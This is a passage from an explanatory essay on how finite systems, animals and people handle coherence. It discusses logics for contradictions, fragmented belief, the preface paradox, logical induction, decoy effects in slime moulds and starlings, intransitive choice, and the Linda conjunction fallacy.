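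Before a system can balance its constraints, it must also find out what they are. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference*, asked language models to reconstruct the network of constraints from sets of sentences. When each claim was connected to few others, OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini got the whole network right half the time. That is promising for a single prompt, but an error in the network can change which beliefs are best, even if the system then balances the constraints perfectly.

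### Does one contradiction ruin everything?

If a finite system can't find all its contradictions, it will probably have some. In standard logic this looks disastrous, because a contradiction implies every claim whatsoever. Suppose one nurse tells a hospital computer that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and another tells it that she isn't. It could then reason as follows:

1. She is allergic to penicillin.
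2. So she is allergic to penicillin or has a broken leg.
3. She is not allergic to penicillin.
4. So she has a broken leg.

The computer could prove in the same way that her leg is not broken. If it believed everything its beliefs implied, it would believe every claim and its denial, so its beliefs would give it no guidance.

The argument applies only to a system that holds a contradiction and also draws every conclusion that follows from it, and no finite system can draw them all. People who contradict themselves about penicillin don't start treating broken legs. But a computer that searches for proofs might still find one that uses a contradiction to reach an unrelated conclusion, and in 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap designed a logic to prevent this. His computer records separately whether it has been told that a claim is true and whether it has been told that the claim is false, so each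 claim has one of four values: told true, told false, told both or told neither.

The computer counts "A or B" as told true if it has been told that either is true, and as told false only if it has been told that both are false. For "not A", it swaps the two records. The patient's file then looks like this:

| Claim | Told true? | Told false? |
|---|---|---|
| She is allergic | Yes | Yes |
| She is not allergic | Yes | Yes |
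| She has a broken leg | No | No |
| She is allergic or has a broken leg | Yes | No |

The second and fourth claims are told true, but the third is not, so the last step of the argument fails. The conflict over penicillin doesn't affect the computer's other records, so a doctor can still rely on what it has recorded about the patient's blood group.

Belnap's logic restricts a step that is often useful, the one from "A or B" and "not A" to B. A man who knows that his keys are in his coat or on the table, and finds that they aren't in his coat, should look on the table. In Belnap's logic this step is safe only if the reports about A don't conflict, so the computer has to check that before taking it. The logic also doesn't determine which nurse is right. The doctor should probably withhold penicillin, because a wrong guess could kill the patient and there are other antibiotics, but that reason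 comes from the consequences of a mistake, not from the logic.

### Keeping beliefs apart

The philosopher David Lewis preferred to keep the standard logic and apply it to fewer beliefs at a time. In a 1982 paper he recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, yet Lewis didn't believe everything they implied. His explanation was that his beliefs were fragmented, and no fragment contained all three claims. When he noticed the conflict, he corrected it.

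Robert Stalnaker used the same idea in the 1980s to explain how anyone can learn something by deduction. On his account, a state of belief is the set of possibilities the believer has not ruled out, so she already believes anything that is true in all of them. If she had only one such state, she would have nothing to learn by deduction. But if she has two separate states, she can believe A in one and "if A then B" in the other without believing B in either, and she learns B when she combines them.

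Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe an agent by listing what information it can use for which purpose. For example, most people who can spell "dreamt" have trouble thinking of an English word that ends in "mt". They can use the information to spell the word, but not to find it from its ending.

Checking consistency takes much less computation when beliefs are fragmented. Suppose the woman with 138 simple claims divides them into three groups of 46 and keeps each group consistent. Each group's table has 2⁴⁶ rows, for a total of about 2 × 10¹⁴. The machine that checks a billion billion rows a second could finish all three tables in about 0.0002 seconds. Checking two of the groups together would require a table with 2⁹² rows, which would take the same machine about 157 years. Cherniak (1983) argued that philosophers had ignored such limits by idealizing human memory, as in W. V. Quine's picture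 of a person's beliefs as one connected web. He thought that any account of rationality should consider how people store their beliefs.

The savings disappear when a task needs two fragments at once. Suppose Lewis was standing on Nassau Street and wanted to reach the railway. He would have left the street at a right angle if the belief that the two were parallel came to mind, but stayed on it until they crossed if his beliefs about their directions came to mind instead.

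A divided system can also lose money even if each part is coherent. Suppose one department of a company has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, and another has 0.4 and 0.6. A bookmaker can sell the first department a $1 ticket on rain for 60 cents and the second a $1 ticket on no rain for 60 cents. The company then loses 20 cents whatever the weather, just as Maya did. The departments could prevent this by consulting each other before they bet, but they would have to know in advance which of their many opinions are relevant to each other.

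### Well-supported beliefs that can't all be true

Even a careful thinker who sees all her beliefs at once may have good reason to keep an inconsistency, as the author in the preface paradox does. In 1965, D. C. Makinson based the paradox on a 1952 textbook by the mathematician Raymond Wilder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, Wilder apologized in the preface for the book's errors, and a 1982 reprint included three pages of corrections.

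Suppose a book makes 500 claims, each with a probability of 0.99, and that the errors are independent. The probability that every claim is true is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 0.7%, so the author should be slightly more confident that the book contains an error than that any one claim is true. But if she believes all 500 claims and also believes that at least one is false, her beliefs are inconsistent. She could make them consistent by dropping the belief that there is an error, which would make her overconfident, or by dropping all 500 claims, which would leave her nothing to publish. Her credences are coherent. The inconsistency appears only when she turns high credences into plain beliefs, which she has to do to write in ordinary sentences.

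Henry Kyburg drew the same lesson from lotteries in 1961. He concluded that a person can reasonably believe each of many claims without believing that they are all true together. Critics ask why inconsistency should then ever bother anyone, as it does philosophers when four attractive principles conflict. One answer is that inconsistency matters more in small sets, and arithmetic supports this. The probability that at least one of several claims is false can't be greater than the sum of their probabilities of being false. If each claim is 99% likely, two are at least 98% likely to be true together, and an author needs at least 99 claims before she can be 99% sure that at least one is wrong. So if four claims conflict, at least one must be less than 99% likely.

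Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, treats the step from separate beliefs to their combination as "lossy" and looks for criteria for when it is reasonable to keep an inconsistent set. Such criteria help a thinker with limited time, because she can ignore a conflict spread over 500 claims and work on a conflict among four.

In one variant of the paradox, even the credences are incoherent. A logic student has to pick 100 truths from a list that contains only logical truths and contradictions. He is confident of each answer but suspects that at least one is wrong. If his answers are all correct, his doubt violates the usual axioms of probability, which require certainty about logical truths. Yet this doubt seems the right attitude for someone who makes mistakes.

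### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) developed a standard for reasoners like this student. Its example is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A credence of about 0.1 seems reasonable until someone calculates the digit.

They treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a stock market. For each mathematical sentence there is a share, which pays out like one of the bookmaker's $1 tickets, and traders can buy or sell it at the reasoner's price. A slow process meanwhile proves theorems one after another, and the reasoner revises its prices every day. It is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from it over time, where a trader must:

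- use a strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days; and
- have bounded risk, so that there is some fixed amount, such as $100, that it can never be down by.

Without the limit on risk, a trader could double its stake after every loss until it won.

Suppose a program turns each whole number into a single digit but takes a very long time to run. The reasoner has a credence of 0.7 that the output for 7 is 0 and a credence of 0.7 that it is 1. A trader can sell the reasoner a share in each claim for a total of $1.40 and pay out at most $1. If the reasoner made the same mistake about 8, 9, 10 and so on, the trader could make at least 40 cents on each number, with no limit on the total. A logical inductor must therefore learn to give such pairs credences that add up to about 1 or less before it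 has run the program on those numbers.

The same goes for the digits of π. If the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents, a trader could profit by selling, so the price has to approach 10 cents unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm simulates more and more traders, gives each a limited budget, and sets prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing. They also prove that the prices converge and that the final prices are coherent. For example, if one sentence implies another, the first sentence's final price is no higher than the second's. But there is never a day when all the prices are final, and the reasoner may be incoherent at any given time.

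This weakens the Dutch book requirement to one that a computer can satisfy. De Finetti's bookmaker needs only one set of bets to show that Maya is incoherent, whereas a logical inductor can lose money to many traders as long as each one's winnings stay bounded. The bound may be very large, though. A logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so it could have absurd credences for its first billion days and still qualify. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and acknowledge that it wastes resources, has poor guarantees about how fast it improves, and has no way to choose what to think about.

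### How much effort is coherence worth?

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths address the question of what to think about with a theory they call resource rationality. They propose that a mind should use whichever way of thinking gives the highest expected utility after subtracting the value of the time and effort spent thinking. Suppose Maya has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Moving halfway to coherence would lower her total squared error by 0.015, and moving the rest of the way would lower it by only another 0.005. If the effort of each move is worth 0.01 of squared error, she should make the first move and skip the second, and so remain slightly incoherent. The theory's weak point is that finding the best way of thinking can itself be a hard problem. Lieder and Griffiths can answer that evolution and learning may already have done much of the searching. But researchers then need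 to measure independently how much time and effort each way of thinking takes, since almost any habit looks sensible if one assumes that the alternatives take enough effort.

### What a finite system could manage

A finite system could meet a requirement to have no contradictions within small groups of simple beliefs. A set of 1,000 beliefs contains 166,167,000 groups of three, and a computer that checks a million groups a second would need less than three minutes. This check would catch Lewis's mistake, which a check of pairs would miss because any two of his three beliefs are consistent. It would not flag the author's 500 claims and her preface. It would miss a contradiction that needs ten beliefs, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, which is too many to check.

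A person who checked one group of three every second would take more than five years, so people have to be selective. A more suitable rule would require them to reconcile two beliefs when a task uses both, and to repair a contradiction they have noticed if something depends on it. A system that can't repair a contradiction immediately can still keep it from affecting unrelated decisions, as Belnap's computer does. It can also learn from repeated losses of the same kind, which is the practical part of logical induction.

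Requirements like these could be too weak if they depend entirely on what a particular creature finds easy. Cherniak accepts that rational creatures might differ, as Una does, in which inferences they can make. Simon Evnine argues against him in *The Universality of Logic* that there are some logical abilities that every rational creature must have. If Evnine is right, a system with limited time and memory can be rational without drawing most conclusions, but it must be able to draw the most basic ones.

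Exact coherence is still possible on a small enough subject. A knockout tournament with 16 teams has 15 matches, so it has 32,768 possible outcomes. A bookmaker with a laptop can give each outcome a probability, make the probabilities add up to 1 and use them to calculate the price of any bet on the tournament. No customer can then make a Dutch book against him. With 64 teams there are about 9 × 10¹⁸ outcomes, so he would have to use a simpler model of the matches or accept that some of his prices may conflict.

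## How coherent are animals and other organisms?

Living things also have limited time and memory, and biologists have tested how consistently they choose, from monkeys down to a single cell without a brain. Many biologists expected consistency. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most offspring, so an animal's choices should look as if they maximize something, such as the energy it gains per hour. If each option has a fixed value for the animal and it always takes the most valuable one, its choices will be transitive. They will also obey two other rules, which Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, describe:

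- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding a worse third option doesn't change the animal's preference between the first two. In a strict version, it doesn't even change the ratio in which the animal chooses them.
- Regularity: adding an option never makes the animal choose an existing one more often.

Suppose a thrush takes berries on 60% of its visits to a feeder and seeds on 40%. An experimenter adds stale bread, which the thrush takes on 10% of visits. Under the strict rule, it should now take berries 54% of the time and seeds 36%. If it takes berries 50% of the time and seeds 40%, it breaks the strict rule but not regularity, because neither share has risen. If it takes berries 70% of the time, it breaks both the strict rule and regularity.

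### A slime mould and a decoy

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that creeps towards food and avoids bright light, which damages it. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) offered it foods that differed in both richness and exposure to light. Its preferences were transitive, meaning they formed a consistent ranking.

The slime mould's choices were less consistent when the number of options changed. In a test described in National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, it had no preference between a food with 3% oatmeal in the dark and one with 5% in bright light. Latty and Beekman then added a food with 1% oatmeal, also in the dark. Psychologists call such an option a decoy, because it is plainly worse than one of the others. Discover reports that the slime moulds then favoured the 3% food over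 the 5% food by about 80% to 20%. Adding the decoy made an existing option more popular, which violates regularity as well as independence.

One explanation is that the slime mould judges foods by comparing them with each other. The 3% food is richer than the decoy and just as dark, so it is clearly the better of the two. The 5% food is richer than the decoy but brighter, so it is better in one respect and worse in the other. Beekman and Latty (2015), in *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, point out that people, bees, birds and individual ants also change their preferences when a decoy is present. Since the slime mould has no neurons, they conclude that valuing things by comparison is not unique to brains.

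The slime mould's inconsistency probably did it little harm. It began with no preference between the two foods, so if they really were about equally good for it, it lost almost nothing by favouring one. When foods differ in only one respect, such as richness, slime moulds consistently choose the better one, according to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on their behaviour.

The worm *C. elegans* shows a stronger reversal. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms preferred one odour to another by about two to one. When a third odour was present, they preferred the second by about two to one, although only about 10% of them went towards the third. The study traces such effects to the way odours interact within single sensory neurons. The third odour may therefore change how the worm detects the other two, before the worm assigns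 them anything like a value.

A group can be more consistent than its members. Beekman and Latty include individual ants among the animals that decoys affect, but *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that colonies of *Temnothorax* ants choosing a new nest are immune to them in some situations. Hemingway (2021) says that frogs and fish also respond to decoys, but that the conditions that produce these violations are still poorly understood.

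### Hungry starlings

Someone might prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Schuck-Paim and colleagues use this example to show that a cycle of preferences does not show irrationality if the chooser's state has changed between choices. They suspected that many experiments on animals had overlooked such changes. An experimenter can describe the options to a person, but an animal must learn about them by trying them repeatedly. If one set of options provides more food than another, the animals that train on it will be less hungry when the test begins.

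They tested the idea on European starlings, with 60 seconds between one feeding opportunity and the next:

| Option | Food units | Delay (seconds) | Units per second of delay | Units per second, including the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.071 |
| Quick | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.016 |

Both decoys give half as much food per second of delay as the large option and the quick option. But over a whole session, a bird that trains with the slow decoy eats considerably more than one that trains with the small decoy. So if the two decoys affect the choice between large and quick differently, a difference in hunger could be the cause.

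Schuck-Paim and colleagues first left out the decoys and gave the birds extra food matching what each decoy would have provided. The birds favoured the large option more strongly when they had eaten less, so hunger alone could shift their preference. Next, six birds trained with the decoys and no correction for hunger. Their preferences shifted in the same direction, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The shift grew over the session, as expected if hunger was building up. Another six birds trained with the decoys but received extra food to equalize what they ate, and the difference disappeared.

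The experiment had only six birds in a group, so it could have missed a small effect of the decoys themselves. Still, the first test makes hunger a convincing explanation of the shift, and a hungry starling and a well-fed one can each have consistent preferences. The explanation is harder to apply to the worms, because their response to odours is innate and doesn't depend on training.

### Giving up food for useless information

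Starlings can also consistently choose the worse of two options. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave six starlings two options. One produced food 20% of the time and immediately signalled whether food was coming. The other produced food 50% of the time but gave no useful signal. With either option, the bird waited ten seconds for the outcome and could not change it.

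The starlings came to choose the informative option 99.9% of the time, and so missed 60% of the food they could have had. When Vasconcelos and colleagues cut that option's chance of producing food to 15% and then to 10%, the birds still chose it, giving up 80% of the available food at 10%. At 5% they chose it about three-quarters of the time. They abandoned it only when it never produced food.

The birds understood the signals. When they chose between two signals directly, they picked the one for certain food over an uncertain one more than 80% of the time, and picked the one for no food over an uncertain one only about 5% of the time.

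Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the preference by how useful such information is to a predator, which can give up a chase once it sees that the prey is certain to escape. Suppose a full chase takes 10 seconds and the predator meets 100 prey of each kind. If it can tell at once which of the first kind will escape, it chases only the 20 it will catch, spending 10 seconds per catch. With the second kind, it has to chase all 100 to catch 50, spending 20 seconds per catch. The informative prey therefore yield twice as many catches per second of chasing, and would still do so if the predator could catch only 10% of them. That fits the starlings' indifference to the falling odds.

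The calculation leaves out the time it takes to find prey, which Vasconcelos and colleagues assume starlings ignore when comparing options. If each prey took another ten seconds to find, the predator would get one of the first kind every 60 seconds and one of the second every 40. The same preference would then get it less food in the wild too. The preference gets it more food only if prey are quick to find or the chances of catching the two kinds are fairly close. But another of their experiments supports the general idea. When the signal came just before the outcome, too late to save a predator any time, the strong preference for the poorer option disappeared.

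This behaviour doesn't violate any of the three rules. A starling that cared enough about early news could choose this way and be coherent, even though it would miss out on food.

### A cycle that brings in the most food

*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) showed that an animal can violate transitivity because it is getting food as fast as possible. The premises are that the options available now indicate what will be available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle from the others (University of Bristol, *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*).

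Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, work through a simplified version with three foods:

| Food | Energy | Handling time | Energy per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| C | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |

The animal can't take anything else while it is handling a food. A and C vanish after one unit of time, whether or not the animal takes them. B stays if it was there at the start, and a food that was absent at the start never appears. Over 20 units of time, the animal does best as follows:

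- Offered A and B, it takes B four times and gets 32, compared with 20 from A.
- Offered B and C, it takes C and then B twice and gets 18 + 16 = 34, compared with 32 from B alone.
- Offered A and C, it takes A and gets 20. If it took C, it would get 18 and then find nothing left.

So it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. To avoid this cycle, the animal would have to make a worse choice from at least one pair and lose at least 2 units of energy. Unlike Nina, whose cycle of job preferences exposed her to a loss, the animal does better with a cycle than it would with transitive choices.

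When the animal is offered all three foods, it takes C first, for a total of 34. Adding B has made it switch from A to C, even though it doesn't take B first. This violates independence. It also violates regularity, because the animal now always takes C first, which it never did when offered only A and C. In the original model, foods can reappear as well as vanish, with various probabilities.

An animal's energy reserves can have a similar effect. Pete Trimmer modelled animals whose choices depend on their state and showed that the best strategy can violate regularity. He found that this can happen under a wider range of conditions when options don't always persist. In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues explain that an option can be valuable as insurance even when the animal isn't using it. Suppose a bird with moderate reserves can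 feed in a hedge, which is safe but has little food, or in a field, which has more food and some hawks. With only these options, it may have to use the field to avoid running low. Adding a garden with a lot of food and a lot of cats lets the bird choose the hedge more often, because it could go to the garden if it came close to starving.

### Have biologists described the options too coarsely?

Huneman and Martens argue that the animal in the three-food example is coherent after all. "Taking C" leads to different results depending on which other foods are available, so they define each option by everything the animal gets over the whole 20 units of time. C followed by two helpings of B gives 34, four helpings of B give 32, A gives 20, and C followed by nothing gives 18. The animal always chooses the best available option, and the ranking contains no cycle.

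They compare this to an example from the economist Amartya Sen. You accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but when he adds that he could also offer you cocaine, you decide to stay at home. You have learned something about him from the extra option. As with the tourist's round trip, the finer description is fair if the chooser has reason to care about the difference, and an animal has an obvious reason to care about 16 more units of energy.

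That defence works where the options predict what comes next. As Fawcett and colleagues point out, they don't in most laboratory tests, though the animal may respond as if they did. If an experimenter allowed the animal only one item of food and it still took B over A, it would get 8 units of energy instead of 20. A finer description of the options wouldn't remove that loss, because the animal would be following a rule that suits a different environment.

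Huneman and Martens also warn that odd behaviour is too easy to explain this way, because a biologist can always suppose that a harmful choice is beneficial in some other environment. The explanation therefore needs testing. Fawcett and colleagues propose exposing groups of animals to different patterns of change in their surroundings, or breeding short-lived species such as fruit flies under different patterns for many generations. The explanation would gain support if decoys had less effect on animals from surroundings where present options don't help predict future ones.

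At present, this explanation fits some cases much better than others. Schuck-Paim and colleagues could manipulate differences in hunger and then remove them. Nobody has identified an equally clear reason for the worm to reverse its preference when it detects a third odour, and the reversal may simply be a side effect of how its neurons work.

*Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms* (Severs and Wang, 2025), a review that covers organisms with and without neurons, treats decision-making as a continuing process in which each decision changes what the organism can do next. If this is right, a list of separate choices will often omit something important. But if biologists include an organism's whole history in the description of every choice, they can no longer find any choice inconsistent, so they have to say in advance which parts of that history are relevant.

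### Capuchins and a second piece of food

A recent study of capuchin monkeys shows how hard it can be to decide what an inconsistency means. D’Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025), in *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, offered twelve capuchins a choice between a piece of a favourite food and the same piece together with a piece of a less preferred food. A monkey that wants as much food as possible should take both pieces. As a group, the monkeys did prefer the two pieces, but some individuals showed no clear preference:

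| Second piece of food | Time between trials | Monkeys with no clear preference |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly as good as the favourite | 10 seconds | 1 of 12 |
| Nearly as good as the favourite | 30 seconds | 0 of 12 |
| Much less preferred | 10 seconds | 8 of 12 |
| Much less preferred | 30 seconds | 5 of 12 |

The monkeys almost always ate the much less preferred food when offered it alone, and they preferred two pieces of it to one. The food seemed to have some value on its own, but for several monkeys it seemed to have none when offered with their favourite food.

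Time may be part of the reason, since eating the poorer food delays the next chance to get the favourite. The monkeys were more willing to take both pieces when the trials were further apart. But they also preferred two pieces of the poorer food to one, even though eating the second piece would cause a similar delay. D'Onofrio and colleagues suggest that sensory feedback and the need for nutrients also influence such choices.

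The monkeys with no clear preference may not have been indifferent. Each monkey made about 60 of these choices in each condition, so a weak preference for two pieces could have gone undetected. The monkeys also had little at stake, because some of the pieces weighed only a few hundredths of a gram and the experimenters hadn't kept them short of food.

### What selection favours

Natural selection favours rules of behaviour that work well over the lives of the animals that follow them. Houston, McNamara and Steer note in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that several rules may do well in the environment where they evolved, but some of them may do very badly in a new one, such as a laboratory.

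Selection doesn't always favour the highest expected number of offspring either. Huneman and Martens discuss an example from the philosopher Samir Okasha, in which one way of feeding always brings 5 units of food and another brings 9 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose each unit of food produces one offspring, so both average 5. If the weather gives every risk-taker the same result each year, then after one good year and one bad year the cautious type has multiplied by 5 × 5 = 25 and the risky type by only 9 × 1 = 9, so the cautious type will take over. The cautious type still maximizes expected utility if utility is the logarithm of the number of offspring. But if animals share some risks and face others individually, using this logarithm as the utility no longer works.

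Animals can be very consistent when a consistent ranking leads directly to more offspring. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) let male flies choose among females from genetically different lines. The males' choices were transitive and led to more offspring. Need can also make an animal more consistent. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, monkeys chose between foods more consistently when they were hungry. One monkey's choices formed several cycles when she was full, but a full monkey loses little by choosing carelessly between an apple and a sweet potato. She also faced most pairs of foods only twice, so some of those cycles may be due to chance.

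These findings suggest that selection favours success in an animal's usual surroundings, and favours consistency to the extent that inconsistent choices would reduce that success. Based on the models of vanishing food, Fawcett and colleagues expect some apparent irrationalities to be stronger in animals that depend on short-lived patches of fruit or nectar than in grazing animals, whose food is steady and widespread. To test this, biologists would need comparable measurements from many species and detailed records of how each species' food supply changes.

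## How coherent are people, and what does incoherence cost them?

People are easier to test than starlings, because an experimenter can simply tell them what the options are. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles in students' choices among five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
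| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw each prize as a number, but saw the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize. The difference in chances between a and e is large enough to notice, so they would take e, and their preferences would form a cycle.

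Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who seemed to choose this way. Over five weeks, each student chose between every pair 20 times. One chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. If preferring one option to another means choosing it more than half the time, six of the eight students had cyclic preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences obeyed it.

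He selected both the students and the gambles, so we can't infer from the experiment how common cycles are. In a shorter test on 36 other students, 13 chose in the cyclic way from these gambles, but only 6 did when the chances of winning were further apart.

### Cycles or changes of mind?

A person can also appear to have a cycle without ever having one. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe an academic who meets her student three times a week, always at the place nearest to where she is teaching:

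- On Mondays she ranks the alumni centre first, then the library, then the coffee shop.
- On Wednesdays she ranks the library first, then the coffee shop, then the alumni centre.
- On Fridays she ranks the coffee shop first, then the alumni centre, then the library.

She prefers the alumni centre to the library on two days out of three, the library to the coffee shop on two, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre on two. The preferences she holds on most days form a cycle, even though her ranking on each day is transitive.

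Shifting rankings can't explain every pattern of choices. If P(A, B) is how often someone chooses A over B, then any mixture of transitive rankings must satisfy

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

The academic just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the maximum allowed. Suppose a colleague chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices are transitive, but his total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so his preferences must sometimes have been cyclic.

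When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's results, six of the eight students exceeded the limit somewhere, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles: Tversky's with the prizes adjusted for inflation, a set with equal expected winnings, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Of the 54 sets of choices, two failed the test, both from the same student. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, two or three failures would be unsurprising even if everyone's rankings were transitive.

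But the test can miss cycles. Suppose that half the time a man prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half he has the opposite preferences. He chooses each option from every pair 50% of the time, so his total is only 0.5, even though his preferences are never transitive. The results therefore show that shifting rankings can explain nearly all the choices, but they don't show that people have such rankings.

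Shifting rankings can also cost people money. The academic has a good reason to change hers. But if someone's ranking of three gambles changed from minute to minute for no reason, a dealer could charge them a cent for a swap after each change, and they might lose at least as much as someone whose preferences form a cycle.

Tversky doubted that his students were irrational. Ignoring small differences saves effort and usually gives good results, unless someone has designed the options to exploit the habit, as Tversky had. Even then, a student who chose the gamble with the bigger prize from a neighbouring pair gave up only 6 to 12 cents in expected winnings. The same habit could cost a car buyer more. Tversky describes a man who means to buy a car for $2,089 but adds power steering, a radio and other extras, each of which seems cheap next to the price of the car. The bill comes to $2,593, and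 he realizes that he would rather have the basic car than spend $504 on extras.

### Linda the bank teller

The best-known evidence of incoherent credences comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most of them, 85%, chose the second.

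Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. If someone's credence is 0.05 that she is a bank teller and 0.1 that she is a feminist bank teller, additivity would require a credence of −0.05 that she is a bank teller but not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well each claim fits the description of Linda, and adding feminism improves the fit.

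Medical expertise did little to prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors to rank how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have various symptoms, and gave them similar problems about other patients. Partial paralysis is unusual in a patient with such a clot and shortness of breath is typical, and the doctors tended to rank the two together as more probable than paralysis alone. They made this error in 91% of such direct comparisons on average. Training in statistics helped more. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error about Linda.

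Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many people are sensibly answering a different question. "Probable" can also mean plausible or credible, and listeners expect a speaker to mention only what is relevant. What Linda studied would be irrelevant to a purely mathematical question, so including it suggests one of these other meanings. They gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, then asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary participant who didn't know the word. Fifteen had made the error, and 12 of those gave no mathematical meaning for the word.

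People make the conjunction error less often when they are asked for numbers of people instead of percentages. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made the error. Tversky and Kahneman thought counting helps people see that one group is part of the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think the main reason is that a question about frequency is less ambiguous.

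Ambiguity can't explain all the errors, because people also make them when they bet. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The main options were:

1. Red, green, red, red, red.
2. Green, red, green, red, red, red.

The second sequence is the first with a green added at the start, so it can win only if the first would have won too, which makes choosing it a dominated strategy. But it has a higher proportion of green, which makes it look more typical of the die. Of those playing for real money, 65% chose it, even though nobody had used the word "probability". The first sequence appears in about 12.5% of games and the second in about 8.1%, so the mistake costs about $1.10 on average. When Tversky and Kahneman showed other students an argument for each sequence, 76% picked the correct argument.

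Kahneman and Hertwig later ran a joint experiment with Barbara Mellers to try to settle the dispute. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated it with 1,032 people. They still found the error about Linda, but not about a second character, James, and they found no support for the idea that ambiguous wording explains the error. People do make this error, but how often depends heavily on the story and the question.

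### Combining sight and touch

Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger (2026) point out in *The conjunction fallacy in perception* that most experiments on this error use stories open to interpretation. Experiments on the senses can be more tightly controlled, and in some of them people follow the rules of probability closely.

In *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (2002), Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge the height of a ridge that they could both see and feel. The ridge was virtual, so the experimenters could make its two heights differ slightly and could make the image harder to read. If the errors of the two senses are independent, the most reliable estimate is a weighted average:

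estimate = w × seen height + (1 − w) × felt height

w = (1/σₛ²) / (1/σₛ² + 1/σₜ²)

Here σₛ and σₜ are the standard deviations of the errors made by sight and touch, so the more precise sense gets more weight. Suppose σₛ is 2 mm and σₜ 4 mm. Then w is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/16), or 0.8. If the ridge looks 56 mm high and feels 51 mm high, the estimate should be 0.8 × 56 + 0.2 × 51 = 55 mm. Its errors have a standard deviation of about 1.8 mm, smaller than for either sense alone.

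Ernst and Banks first measured how precise each sense was by itself and then used the formula to predict how people would combine the two. The predictions were close. As the image got noisier, people relied less on sight and more on touch, by about the amount the formula predicted.

The participants didn't have to know the formula. Seeing and handling the same objects over a lifetime gives the nervous system many chances to learn how reliable each sense is, whereas few people ever find out whether they were right about someone like Linda. Children seem to need years of practice with their senses. Although children younger than about eight can pick things up, Monica Gori and colleagues reported in 2008 that they let one sense dominate instead of combining the two in this way.

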